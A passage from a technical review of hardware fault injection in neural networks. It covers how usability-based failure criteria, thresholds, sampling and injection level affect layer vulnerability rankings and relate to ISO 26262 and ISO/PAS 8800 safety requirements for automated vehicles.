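| Effect on the final output | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 700 | 850 |
| Box shifts by up to 1 cm | 150 | 40 |
| Box shifts by 1 to 5 cm | 130 | 10 |
| Object missing | 20 | 100 |

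There is time to duplicate only one layer. The right choice depends on what counts as a failure:

| Failure rule | LVF of A | LVF of B | Protect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 0.30 | 0.15 | A |
| Shift over 5 cm or missing object | 0.02 | 0.10 | B |
| Shift over 1 cm or missing object | 0.15 | 0.11 | A |

If the gripper tolerates shifts of 5 centimetres, an engineer who counts every changed output as a failure will duplicate layer A, and 5% of all faults will still make the output unusable. Duplicating layer B would reduce this to 1%. But the usability rule has to match the gripper. If the robot later gets a narrower gripper that tolerates only 1 centimetre, layer A becomes the better choice, even though the network and the faults are the same.

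The steering network shows a similar effect. When Nazzari corrupted the second-to-last addition, the steering angle most often changed by less than 1°. Under exact match, all these changes would count as failures, and the layer's LVF could be as high as 0.47, compared with at most 0.43 for any convolution. Under the 5° rule, its LVF is about 0.02, the lowest in the network.

Some layers are much less sensitive than others to the rule for what counts as a failure. Errors in PilotNet's final multiplication nearly always changed the steering angle by more than 90°, so they would count as failures under any sensible limit. Errors in its last addition caused changes of every size, so that layer's LVF depends heavily on the limit.

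### How reliable the ranking is

Cano-Páez and colleagues warn that designers can identify the critical layers correctly only if the injection campaign is statistically accurate. A campaign large enough for the whole network may be too small for individual layers. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected about 5,000 faults of each kind into YOLO. If they spread these evenly over its 32 layers, each layer received about 156 of each kind, and an LVF of 0.20 could be off by 6 percentage points in either direction.

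Simulation makes larger samples practical. Distinguishing a *u* of 0.73 from one of 0.74, the values for the steering network's second and third convolutions, takes roughly 15,000 simulated errors per layer. Nazzari ran 5,000 for each of 45 photographs, or 225,000 per layer. But 45 photographs cover few of the roads a car will drive on, and simulating more errors on the same photographs does not add roads. The loss-change measure needs fewer injections to rank layers, but it cannot replace *u* in the robustness formula.

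Even an accurate ranking of layers is an average over many inputs. A layer may need protection when a classifier can barely tell a truck from a van, but not when the picture is clear. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to predict which inputs and which parts of the main network are vulnerable, and used its predictions to adjust the protection during operation. The small network identified critical inputs and components with over 95% accuracy, and the method reduced the computing overhead by 42% on average without lowering the main network's accuracy.

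Designers can also use a ranking to decide where each layer runs. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) split the layers of five image classifiers between two kinds of accelerator chip. They measured how much faults in each layer reduced accuracy, then used the same genetic algorithm as Bolchini and colleagues to balance speed, energy and expected loss of accuracy. Their split raised accuracy under faults by an average of 9.81 percentage points compared with one that ignored faults, but added 2.38% to the running time and 3.34% to the energy use.

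Their ranking is based on correctness. A designer could replace the loss of accuracy with the share of unusable outputs and keep the rest of the search, but would first need a rule for deciding which labels the receiving system can use.

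## Why usability results are hard to measure and compare

To rank designs by usability, an engineer has to write an oracle, set a threshold, run enough tests and choose where to inject faults. Any of these choices can reverse the ranking. Two laboratories can therefore test the same network and publish usability rates that aren't comparable.

### Writing an oracle before the user exists

Comparing outputs exactly takes a line or two of code, but a usability oracle requires knowledge of the downstream system. For the driving experiments in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, the researchers had to decide how close the car could safely come to an object or a lane edge. They chose by hand the software variables that mattered most for the car's commands, then modified and recompiled the driving software so that they could corrupt those variables. They also ran each drive 50 times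 without a fault to learn how much it normally varied.

Even then, they could inject faults into the graphics processor only when it ran Nvidia's DriveAV. Their injection tool and Baidu's Apollo needed different driver versions, and fixing the mismatch would have required the vendor's help. The paper therefore has no hardware-fault results for Apollo to compare with those for DriveAV.

Labelling outputs by hand is also slow. Turco and colleagues labelled 68,001 segmentation masks, which would take about 190 hours at ten seconds each.

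The downstream system often doesn't exist yet. In their 2024 review of the field, Bolchini and colleagues note that engineers can corrupt a network in software as soon as it is trained, but tests on the real hardware usually come late in the design, when changes are expensive. A full usability test also has to wait for the planner or the robot. If the planner later changes, for example to brake for obstacles within 40 metres instead of 50, some of the old labels become wrong.

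The best remedy is to save the corrupted outputs as well as their labels. A million corrupted steering angles, at four bytes each, take up four megabytes, and an engineer can apply a new oracle to them in seconds. Turco's masks would take up about 140 gigabytes without compression, which still fits on one disk. Saving outputs doesn't work for closed-loop tests, because a different planner would have led to different camera images.

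### One set of errors, three failure rates

Suppose an engineer injects ten faults into each of two hypothetical steering networks, P and Q, and measures how far each fault moves the steering angle:

| Network | Errors after ten faults | Over 1° | Over 5° | Over 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1°, 0.2°, 0.2°, 0.3°, 0.5°, 0.6°, 0.8°, 60°, 75°, 90° | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Q | 0.3°, 0.9°, 2°, 3°, 4°, 4.8°, 5.5°, 7°, 9°, 12° | 80% | 40% | 10% |

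P's failure rate is the same at 5° and 10° because P has no errors between 0.8° and 60°. Q's failure rate falls from 80% at 5° to 10% at 10°, so Q looks worse than P at the first threshold and better at the second. A paper that reported only the rates at 5° would not show this reversal.

The driving experiments show the same sensitivity. Besides counting hazards, the researchers counted runs in which the car came closer to an object, or strayed further from the lane centre, than in any fault-free run. Corrupting Apollo's steering angle affected 46% of runs by this stricter rule, but hazards were rare.

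The stricter limit also depends on how many fault-free runs the researchers made. If an extra fault-free run is no different from the first 50, it has a 1 in 51 chance of setting a new extreme on each measure, so up to 4% of fault-free runs would count as affected. The published figure for the throttle was 7%, so more than half of it could be ordinary variation.

Instead of defending one threshold, researchers can publish the failure rate at every threshold *x*:

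*S*(*x*) = faults that cause an output error above *x* ÷ all faults.

A reader whose car tolerates 3° can then look up the failure rate at 3°, which is 30% for P and 60% for Q. The curve works well when the tolerance is a single number, such as an angle. A detector may have separate limits for overlap, precision and recall, and few readers could use a failure rate that varies with all three. For detectors, publishing the saved outputs is more useful.

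### Test time and rare failures

Simulating each fault injected into DriveAV's graphics processor took about five minutes. The 800 injections for one driving scenario took 2.7 days, and the 2,400 for all three took about eight days. The researchers stopped there because they had seen no safety violation and thought more runs would take too long.

If 2,400 runs produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as one violation per 800 faults, at 95% confidence. When each fault has a probability *p* of causing a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁴⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 0.125%. In general, the upper limit after *n* runs without a violation is about 3/*n*. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million runs, or about 28 years of simulation on one machine and ten days on a thousand.

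The limit of 0.125% is valid only if the runs are independent and represent the driving the car will do. All 2,400 runs came from three motorway drives. Suppose some drives contain a moment when a random fault can cause an accident, and 800 faults are enough to reveal it. Finding no such moment in three drives is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 63% of all drives having one. Drives differed in the search for critical faults in Apollo, where the share of frames with a critical fault was 0% in one city drive, 0.88% in another and 1.96% in the third.

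Photographs cause the same problem. If an engineer injects *m* faults on each photograph, the *n* results are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same photograph. With 10,000 faults spread over 50 photographs and a correlation of only 0.05, the test is worth about 900 independent trials. Using a new photograph for each fault would make it worth the full 10,000, with the same number of faulty runs.

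Closed-loop tests need a different way to save time, such as first replaying recorded sensor data to find the faults worth simulating. Only about 46 of the 2,400 faults changed a command to the car. If the engineers could find these faults by replay, they would have to simulate about four hours of driving instead of 200. The replay has to continue long enough after each fault, because an error in the software's stored map or object list may not affect a command until later.

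### Sampling the possible faults

A network usually has too many possible faults to test them all. To check how well testing only a sample works, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues tested every stuck-bit fault in the weights of two small image classifiers in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*. Testing all 17,174,144 faults in ResNet-20 took 37 days, and testing the 141 million in MobileNetV2 took 54.

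The usual formula for the size of a random sample is

*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*² × (*N* − 1) / (*t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*))),

where *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* the margin of error, *p* the expected failure rate and *t* a constant for the confidence level (2.58 for 99%). When *p* is unknown, engineers set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For ResNet-20 with a margin of 1%, the formula gives 16,625 faults. If each of these required a five-minute driving simulation, the campaign would last 58 days.

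The formula assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure. This assumption does little harm if an engineer wants one figure for the whole network, but it fails when they use the same sample to compare layers. Only 27 of the 16,625 sampled faults fell in ResNet-20's first layer. The margin of error averaged 1.57% across ResNet-20's layers and 3.28% across MobileNetV2's, above the intended 1%.

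Ruospo and colleagues therefore drew a separate sample for each bit position in each layer. With *p* set to 0.5 everywhere, ResNet-20 needed 4.9 million injections. They reduced this to 207,837 by assigning a lower *p* to bits whose flips barely change a weight, and the average margin per layer was still only 0.08%.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, go further by also taking the stored value into account. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes a number below 2 enormous, but it makes a number of 2 or more almost zero. TreeFI divides a layer's values into ranges in which a flip has a similar effect, and injects more faults into ranges that are common or hard to predict. It then weights each range's failure rate by how often its values occur:

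failure rate = Σ *W*(*k*) × *p*(*k*),

where *W*(*k*) is the share of values in range *k* and *p*(*k*) the failure rate measured there. If 95% of a layer's values are below 2 and 20% of the flips there cause a failure, while 1% do so among the rest, the layer's failure rate for this bit is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 19%.

For a small classifier, ResNet8, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and 7 hours 13 minutes for an earlier sampling method. TreeFI's estimates were also closer to the results of an exhaustive test. Over five networks, it needed 44.9 times fewer injections on average for faults in computed values, and 72.1 times fewer at best. The reduction was smaller for faults in weights, about 11 times on average, because weights vary less.

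Bires and colleagues count a failure when the top label changes. Checking whether the downstream task still succeeds instead would not bias the estimate, because the weights *W*(*k*) depend only on the stored values. But the margin of error might change, and a margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful for failures that occur once in a thousand faults. TreeFI reduces the number of injections but not the time each one takes.

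### Where the fault enters

A statistically sound sample of injected faults can still contain the wrong faults. Many researchers inject faults at the application level by flipping bits in a network's weights or layer outputs. Instruction-level injection is closer to the hardware because it corrupts the registers and arithmetic units that the program's instructions use.

Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, tested whether the level at which faults are injected affects the choice of a protection method. They compared three methods that limit how large the values inside a network can become. At the instruction level, they simulated permanently stuck bits in a GPU and counted how often each one changed a value. At the application level, they then flipped bits at similar rates.

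For the image classifier ResNet18, with roughly one wrong bit in 100,000, they measured these accuracies:

| Protection | No fault | Flipped bits in weights (application level) | Stuck bits in arithmetic units (instruction level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 30.7% | 67.3% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 84.1% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 72.8% | 30.6% | 71.7% |
| Ranger | 88.1% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

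The order of the protection methods reversed completely between the two kinds of fault. Ranger ranked first against corrupted weights but last against faulty arithmetic units, where using no protection would have been better. At a tenth of the error rate, however, Ranger came first in both tests.

The study gives stronger evidence that the ranking of methods changes between the two tests than that any one method is best. For MobileNetV2, its results section favours Adaptive Clipper at the instruction level, but its conclusion names Swap ReLU6. The tests also put faults in different places, weights in one and arithmetic units in the other, so the reversal may come partly from that difference and not only from the level.

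The level also determines which outcomes can occur. No application-level fault crashed the program, but up to 47.5% of register faults did. If 475 of 1,000 faults crash the program and 100 make the output unusable, the usability failure rate is 10% of all faults but 19% of the runs that finish. Readers can't convert between the two rates unless the paper reports the number of crashes.

Instruction-level tests took about 96 hours and application-level tests about 3, but they ran on different computers. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) show in *ENFOR-SA* that greater realism doesn't always take so much longer. They simulate faults in a systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours. Their tool runs the network as ordinary software until it reaches the piece of a matrix multiplication where the fault should occur. It then simulates the circuit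 in detail for that piece, updating every register in each clock cycle, injects the fault, and passes the result back to the software.

This took 6% longer on average than injecting faults purely in software. Simulating the first layer of ResNet50 on a whole chip with an 8 × 8 array took 76 minutes, compared with about six seconds for the array alone.

Software injection changed the top label in an average of 2.98% of cases across ten networks, but the circuit simulation changed it in only 0.55%. Many hardware faults disappear before they reach the software. For example, a corrupted weight has no effect if the array multiplies it by zero. Other faults spread in ways that a single flipped value does not reproduce. One control signal makes a unit take over the running total of the unit above it, and an error in that signal corrupts every unit further down the column.

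Esposito and colleagues had found the opposite bias. In their tests, at most 10% of application-level faults changed a prediction, compared with up to 31% of instruction-level faults. Their faults were permanent and could affect a run repeatedly, whereas those of Tonetto and colleagues were momentary.

No single correction factor would fix the software results. In the ENFOR-SA experiments, software injection overstated the rate by a factor of 1.6 for GoogLeNet and 11 for DeiT-T, a small vision transformer. It also ranked DeiT-T as the most vulnerable network, while the circuit simulation ranked MobileNetV2 first.

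When a circuit description is available, the extra 6% is small and worth accepting, because the results may differ by a factor of ten. Tonetto and colleagues used the open-source Gemmini design, but few manufacturers publish such descriptions of their chips. Engineers without one can inject faults at the instruction level, or use error patterns measured on real operations, as the CLASSES simulator does. A usability oracle can still judge the final output in either case.

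### What 85 papers measured

The review by Bolchini and colleagues covers 85 papers from January 2019 to March 2024 and classifies the 76 that contain new technical work. It divides most of the metrics in those 76 papers into conventional and application-aware ones. Conventional metrics include the SDC rate, the architectural vulnerability factor and the failure rate in FIT. Application-aware metrics, such as the share of usable outputs, are specific to a task.

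Bolchini and colleagues consider both groups legitimate, but find that the variety makes methods hard to compare. They ask researchers who use an application-aware metric to also report a commonly used one.

A common metric would show whether two laboratories started from similar errors, although it would not make their usability rates comparable. Suppose both report that 2% of faults made the output unusable, but the output changed in 20% of runs at the first laboratory and 5% at the second. Then 90% of the changes were harmless at the first and 60% at the second. The equal usability rates would hide a large difference in the faults, networks or oracles.

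The review also shows that few studies examine anything beyond the network itself. Only three of the 76 papers assess safety, meaning the absence of catastrophic consequences. Most use image classifiers, for which a usability rule often amounts to checking the label. Authors often compare a new protection method only with the unprotected network. Just 14 of the papers come with public software, so other researchers can seldom rerun an old method under a new oracle.

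### A benchmark without a user

*Benchmark Suite for Resilience Assessment of Deep Learning Models* (Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, 2026) begins to address the problem with a public set of test cases. It provides 16 trained networks for classifying or segmenting images, each with its data, training settings, a list of faults to inject and the results of injecting them. Running all the experiments took 38 days of computing time.

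Sharing the trained weights matters because the same architecture can react differently to faults after a different training run. The researchers trained ResNet20 five times to an accuracy of about 91% and injected the same faults each time. The share of wrong predictions differed by up to 0.28 percentage points, or about 466,000 of 166 million predictions. The training method had a much larger effect on how many faults left the output scores exactly the same. With an optimiser called Adam, at least 12% more of the faults did so.

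The suite also contains each network in two software frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, with the same weights. For the segmentation network, Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Suite to Evaluate DNN’s Resilience*, give results that depend on the definition of a failure:

| Failure rule | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixel changes | 20.1% | 11.3% |
| At least 1% of pixels change, or a class appears or vanishes | 1.35% | 2.31% |

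The TensorFlow version looks more robust under exact match and less robust under the tolerance rule. Bolchini and colleagues suspect that the frameworks use different convolution algorithms. They designed the segmentation test for a margin of error of 3 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between 1.35% and 2.31%. However, they used the same faults in both versions, which makes the comparison more precise than that margin suggests.

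The 1% rule is the closest thing the suite has to a usability criterion. It allows small changes but does not model how the mask is used, and competing segmentation rules, including this one, give different results for a missing pedestrian. For classifiers, the suite only checks whether the scores or the label changed.

The classification scheme includes object detection and regression, such as steering, but the suite contains no networks for either task. A changed output is most likely to remain usable in these tasks. To measure usability, the suite would also need a fixed downstream system for each network, such as a specific planner version, and an oracle that every laboratory runs unchanged.

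### A minimum report

Until such a benchmark exists, researchers can make their usability results much easier to compare by publishing a few more numbers. For a hypothetical steering network, a minimum report might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault model | one flipped bit per run in a GPU register, injected at the instruction level |
| Inputs | 50 road photographs, 200 faults on each |
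| Crashes and hangs | 700 of 10,000 runs |
| Exact-match failures | 2,400 runs (24%) |
| Change in accuracy | average error against the true angle rises from 2.0° to 2.9° in the runs that finish |
| Usability failures | 310 runs (3.1%) |
| Oracle and threshold | unusable if the angle is more than 5° from the fault-free angle |
| 95% confidence interval for usability failures | roughly 2% to 4%, allowing for the repeated photographs |

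The fault model must state the level at which faults are injected, since that alone may change how the protection methods rank. The exact-match rate is the common metric that the 2024 review calls for, and readers can use it to calculate that 13% of the changed outputs were unusable. For a classifier, the change in accuracy would be the share of labels that changed, together with the accuracy before and after the faults.

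Treating the 10,000 runs as independent would give a much narrower interval, from 2.8% to 3.5%. The wider interval assumes a correlation of 0.05 between faults on the same photograph. The researchers would have to estimate that correlation from their own data. A reader who wants to use a limit other than 5° still needs the curve *S*(*x*) or the saved angles.

In a closed-loop test, the inputs are the drives or missions, and the report should also name the planner version and any active backup. It should give the number of different drives alongside the number of runs, because 2,400 runs on three drives are weaker evidence than 2,400 runs that each use a different drive.

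## Whether usability is an acceptable standard for safety-critical systems

Biasielli and colleagues designed their checker for a satellite's photos, not for its navigation, which is critical to the mission. If the checker accepts an unusable photo, the mistake leads to "no dangerous situation".

By 2022, Bolchini and colleagues, from the same group, were applying the usability criterion to networks that steer cars. They also used it during design to choose which layers to leave unduplicated, rather than during operation to judge results. If a fault in one of those layers turns the steering wheel by 40°, the system has no second copy of the layer to compare against, so it cannot detect the fault that way.

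Bolchini and colleagues cite the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, but their 5° limit does not come from it, so meeting that limit does not show that a network meets the standard.

### What ISO 26262 requires of hardware

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 set safety goals for a vehicle, such as "the car must not leave its lane unintentionally". Each goal has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (the most demanding), based on how likely and how severe a failure would be.

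ISO 26262 sets a target for how often random hardware faults may violate a safety goal. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives this target as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) gives the same ASIL D limit as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. All the hardware behind a safety goal shares this allowance, so a chip that runs a neural network can rarely use all of it. For example, if one control unit accounts for 3 FIT under ASIL D, only 7 FIT remain for everything else.

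Ten FIT is a tiny risk for one driver, but the risk adds up across a continent. If Europe's 268 million cars each drove for an hour a day at exactly 10 FIT, there would be about three violations a day. Bolchini and colleagues make a similar calculation but get the wrong result. They start from two faults per thousand billion hours and 268 million cars, and arrive at one fault per car every 3.7 hours. With these inputs, the whole fleet would have one fault about every 1,900 hours, even if every car drove nonstop.

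ISO 26262 also limits how long a fault may last. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time needed to detect a fault and reach a safe state must be shorter than the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between the fault and the hazardous event. In the earlier steering example, a 5° error made a car travelling at 20 m/s drift sideways by 80 centimetres in 1.4 seconds. If that drift is the hazard, the car has less than 1.4 seconds to detect the fault and reach a safe state. A wrong output is therefore acceptable under the standard if the car reaches a safe state in time.

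Engineers also have to show how well their protection works. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines diagnostic coverage as the share of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), this coverage often determines whether a design reaches its Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and the ISO 26262 standard requires extensive fault injection.

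### Safe faults and usable outputs

The category of "safe faults" in ISO 26262 resembles the usability criterion. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, defines a safe fault as one that does not significantly increase the probability of violating a safety goal. A fault that always shifts the steering angle by 0.1° would probably count as safe, although an exact comparison would treat every output as a failure.

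The classification directly affects whether a design passes. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* divides a chip's total failure rate into safe faults, multiple-point faults (which do harm only in combination), single-point faults (which are dangerous and have no protection) and residual faults (which get past the protection). The single-point fault metric is then

1 − (single-point faults + residual faults) ÷ all faults.

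Suppose a hypothetical steering chip without protection has 1,000 FIT of faults, of which 400 change the steering angle. If 320 of those 400 change it by less than 5°, the results depend on which changes count as dangerous:

| | Any change is dangerous | Only changes of 5° or more are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous faults | 400 FIT | 80 FIT |
| Safe faults | 600 FIT | 920 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | 60% | 92% |
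| Below 100 FIT (ASIL B and C) | no | yes |

Whether the chip meets the failure-rate target depends on which rule is used, so the engineer has to justify the 5° limit as carefully as they would a physical protection mechanism.

A fault is not safe just because one output is usable, since safety depends on everything the fault may cause. Suppose a stuck bit makes the output unusable for one image in 10,000. In a test on random images, about 99.99% of the outputs would be usable, but a car processing 20 images per second would get an unusable output about every eight minutes.

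Engineers also have to consider combinations of faults. A latent fault does no harm by itself but can prevent the system from detecting a dangerous condition. If the circuit that compares two copies of a layer always reports a match, every output remains correct, and a test that injects one fault at a time would classify the defect as harmless. A later fault in either copy would then go undetected. ISO 26262 has a separate metric for latent faults, but the usability tests described so far have no equivalent.

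Some engineers demand more certainty than the standard's wording does. In *New categories of Safe Faults in a processor-based Embedded System*, Gursoy, Jenihhin and colleagues (2019) count a fault as safe only if it is guaranteed never to cause a failure. They studied a small processor with 115,137 possible stuck-at faults and identified constraints on its operation. For example, the top 11 address bits were always zero because the data memory was much smaller than the address range. They gave these constraints to a program that searches for inputs that could reveal a fault, and they counted the fault as safe if no such input could exist.

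In one processor, 5,434 faults, or 4.7% of the total, were identified as safe. Excluding them raised the measured coverage of the processor's self-test from about 84% to 88%, with no change to the test. Sampling a steering network's outputs cannot provide a similar guarantee that a fault is safe, because the same fault may matter on the next image.

### Errors that recur or accumulate

A tolerated error may be the first sign of a permanent defect, so a system should log every mismatch. Biasielli and colleagues exclude such defects by assuming at most one bit flip per run and treating each fault as an independent event.

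Logging mismatches can quickly distinguish a permanent defect from soft errors. Suppose soft errors cause one mismatch per 10,000 hours, and 1% of first mismatches come from a permanent defect that causes another within an hour. The chance of a second soft error in that hour is about 1 in 10,000, so a second mismatch is about 100 times as likely to come from a permanent defect as from another soft error. The car can then switch to a backup or ask for a repair, even if both outputs were usable.

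A system can log a mismatch only where it compares results, so with selective duplication, a stuck wire may go unnoticed in the unprotected layers. Those layers need a separate test for permanent faults. When the car starts, it could run a few stored images through the network and check that the results exactly match stored answers. Such tests are also incomplete. The self-test that Gursoy and colleagues used missed about 12% of the faults that they had not shown to be safe.

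Harmless errors can also accumulate. Ruospo and colleagues warn that bit flips build up in stored weights. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) reports results for one and ten faults in three image classifiers. A single flipped sign or exponent bit in a weight caused a wrong label for roughly 7% to 10% of the images that the network otherwise classified correctly. With ten such flips, the rate was at least 50%. This is about what independent faults would produce, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is 52%.

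How much this matters depends on how quickly flips accumulate. The weights of ResNet-50, one of the three classifiers, take up about 820 megabits. Li and colleagues estimated 20.49 FIT per megabit for a 16-nanometre chip, so memory of this size would have about 17,000 FIT, or one flip every 60,000 hours. Ten flips would take 600,000 hours of driving. Accumulation is therefore a weak objection for a car that reloads its weights from a protected copy at every start, but a stronger one for a satellite, which may run for years under heavier radiation. Since the weights should never change, a checksum can detect any flip without an oracle.

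### Rare situations and new uses

An oracle may also miss the rare situation in which an error is dangerous. For a chip with 17,000 FIT to meet the 10 FIT limit, at most about one fault in 1,700 can violate a safety goal. Roughly 5,000 fault injections without a violation would support this at 95% confidence, but only if they cover situations in the same proportions as the car will encounter them.

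Engineers can compensate with a stricter threshold. By the earlier drift calculation, a steering-wheel limit of 1.5° is appropriate at 30 m/s, while 14° is acceptable at 10 m/s. Using 1.5° at every speed would cover the worst case but might require duplicating more layers, which slows every run. A stricter threshold also helps only if the oracle measures the right quantity. Raising a detector's required recall from 90% to 95% would still allow it to miss one pedestrian among twenty objects.

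Another objection is that outputs that were usable before a software update may not be usable after it, for example if the planner starts to use an object's exact position. Nazzari points out that designers can change the oracle at any time, but results from the old oracle do not carry over to the new one.

Whether a fault is safe can also depend on the software in ordinary processors. Gursoy and colleagues counted 370 faults as safe only because the program never used two division instructions. Some of those faults could become dangerous if a programmer added a division. Engineers therefore have to reassess safe faults after a software change, whether or not the system contains a neural network.

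Usability is hardest for suppliers to apply as a standard. A supplier may develop a control unit as a "safety element out of context", working from assumed requirements because it doesn't know the final vehicle. It cannot test usability because it doesn't know what will receive the output. It can instead use a strict correctness-based measure and report a failure rate that includes every fault, whether or not the fault would violate a safety goal. The car maker can then use a usability-based measure to determine which faults are harmless.

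### A safety argument for range-limited networks

Geissler and colleagues present a prototype safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Their networks check the values after certain layers against the range seen in fault-free runs and replace any value outside it. One method, Clipper, replaces the value with zero. Another, Backflip, uses the size of the wrong value to estimate what it was before a bit flipped. Neither reliably restores the exact value, so the safety case depends on the network still giving the right label.

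They divide the main goal, that the system is "sufficiently safe" despite soft errors, into three smaller goals:

| Goal | Evidence | Important assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Detect critical soft errors | About 99% or more of the wrong labels came with an out-of-range value | The simulated faults represent real ones |
| Reduce their effect | Clipper and Backflip made wrong labels at least 38 times rarer | The system can rerun the network or use a backup if a result is not a valid number |
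| Avoid making errors more severe | The share of dangerous label changes stayed similar or fell | Confusing one road user with another that is at least as vulnerable is harmless |

They combine the goals in a formula for risk:

risk = Σ *F* × [(1 − *D*) + (1 − *M*)] × severity,

where the sum runs over the types of fault, *F* is the probability that a fault occurs, *D* the probability of detecting it and *M* the probability of mitigating it. If both protections are 99% effective, the bracket is 0.02. Without any protection it is 2, which is too high, because a fault cannot cause more than one loss each time. The formula is therefore a cautious approximation that works well only when both protections are good.

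The detection results are strong for the faults tested. The tests flipped one random bit per image in the weights or computed values of ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. For weight faults, an out-of-range value almost always meant a wrong label or an invalid result. For faults in computed values, 2% to 18% of detections, excluding invalid results, were false alarms in which the label was still right. These false alarms do little harm because the network replaces the value and continues. The figures date from 2021 and cover classifiers introduced between 2012 and 2015.

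Geissler and colleagues judged severity using 1,100 traffic-camera images, with the object classes divided into vulnerable road users, other road users and background. They counted a label change as dangerous if it moved an object to a less vulnerable group, such as from pedestrian to background. Up to 41% of the wrong labels caused by weight faults were dangerous, as were up to 78% of those caused by faults in computed values. In the unprotected network, faults in computed values most often turned objects into background.

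This rule, like the label groups of Laskar and colleagues, excludes faults that only make the car more cautious, such as one that makes the network label background as a pedestrian. However, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) treats false detections of stop signs as a safety concern because a car that stops without reason may be hit from behind.

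The assumption about rerunning the network is also doubtful when the fault is in a stored weight. The rerun reads the same flipped weight, so it is likely to give another invalid result unless the system reloads the weight first. With ten weight faults, even the protected versions of VGG-16 and AlexNet gave invalid results for 22% and 26% of images. A car that made an emergency stop each time would hardly be usable, and stopping on a motorway could be dangerous.

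The gap between errors per image and failures per hour is even larger. A single weight fault caused ResNet-50 to mislabel 1.8% of images, and a fifty-fold reduction would lower this to 0.036%. Multiplying 17,000 FIT by this rate is valid only if a few faults cause wrong labels on every image and all other faults are harmless. The result, about 6 FIT, would then appear to meet the ASIL D limit.

The remaining errors could instead come from every flip of the highest exponent bit, which is one in 32 of all flips. Each would then cause about 1.2% of images to be mislabeled, or one every four seconds at 20 images per second, and such faults would occur at about 525 FIT. Some of the wrong labels would be harmless, but nobody can tell from the average error rate whether the design is nearer to 6 FIT or 525, so an engineer has to publish the results for each fault.

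Geissler and colleagues state openly that the end user must define "sufficiently safe". This openness strengthens their argument because readers can see which assumptions to test. The assumption about realistic faults needs particular care because, in the 2024 comparison by Esposito and colleagues, one range-limiting method ranked first against corrupted weights but last against stuck bits in arithmetic units.

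### Guidance on AI in road vehicles since 2024

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, explicitly mentions neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). The most detailed guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers undesired behaviour of the whole vehicle caused by AI components, including behaviour that results from random hardware errors.

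This focus on the vehicle is compatible with usability, but Hawkins explains that developers must still meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults. Different rules can apply to parts of the same system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a pre-processing step that doesn't use AI, which falls under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system.

Hawkins also shows how to derive a tolerance from the needs of the downstream system. In the example, a detector receives many video frames of each stop sign, so the car can still stop if the detector misses the sign in a few of them. Hawkins starts with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then accounts for braking distance and the number of frames the planner needs. By this calculation, the detector must find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and must place them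 within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Whether the 95% limit is safe still depends on how the misses are distributed. At 20 m/s and 30 frames per second, a car receives 120 frames while it covers the last 80 metres. A detector could score 95% over 20 signs by missing six frames of each, which would probably be harmless. It could also score 95% by missing all 120 frames of one sign, and the car might then drive through the junction. A persistent hardware fault could easily cause the second pattern. Hawkins leaves hardware faults out of the example, so an engineer who includes them should also set a limit for each sign.

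ISO/PAS 8800 also covers later changes, with sections on periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, collecting data from vehicles in use, and approving a network again after retraining. An engineer would also need to repeat a usability assessment at these points.

ISO does not provide detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because AI applications vary too much and change too quickly. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but this translation is missing for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Before setting a usability limit for a network in such a car, an engineer would have to determine how often the car may violate each safety goal and how much of that allowance the network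 may use.
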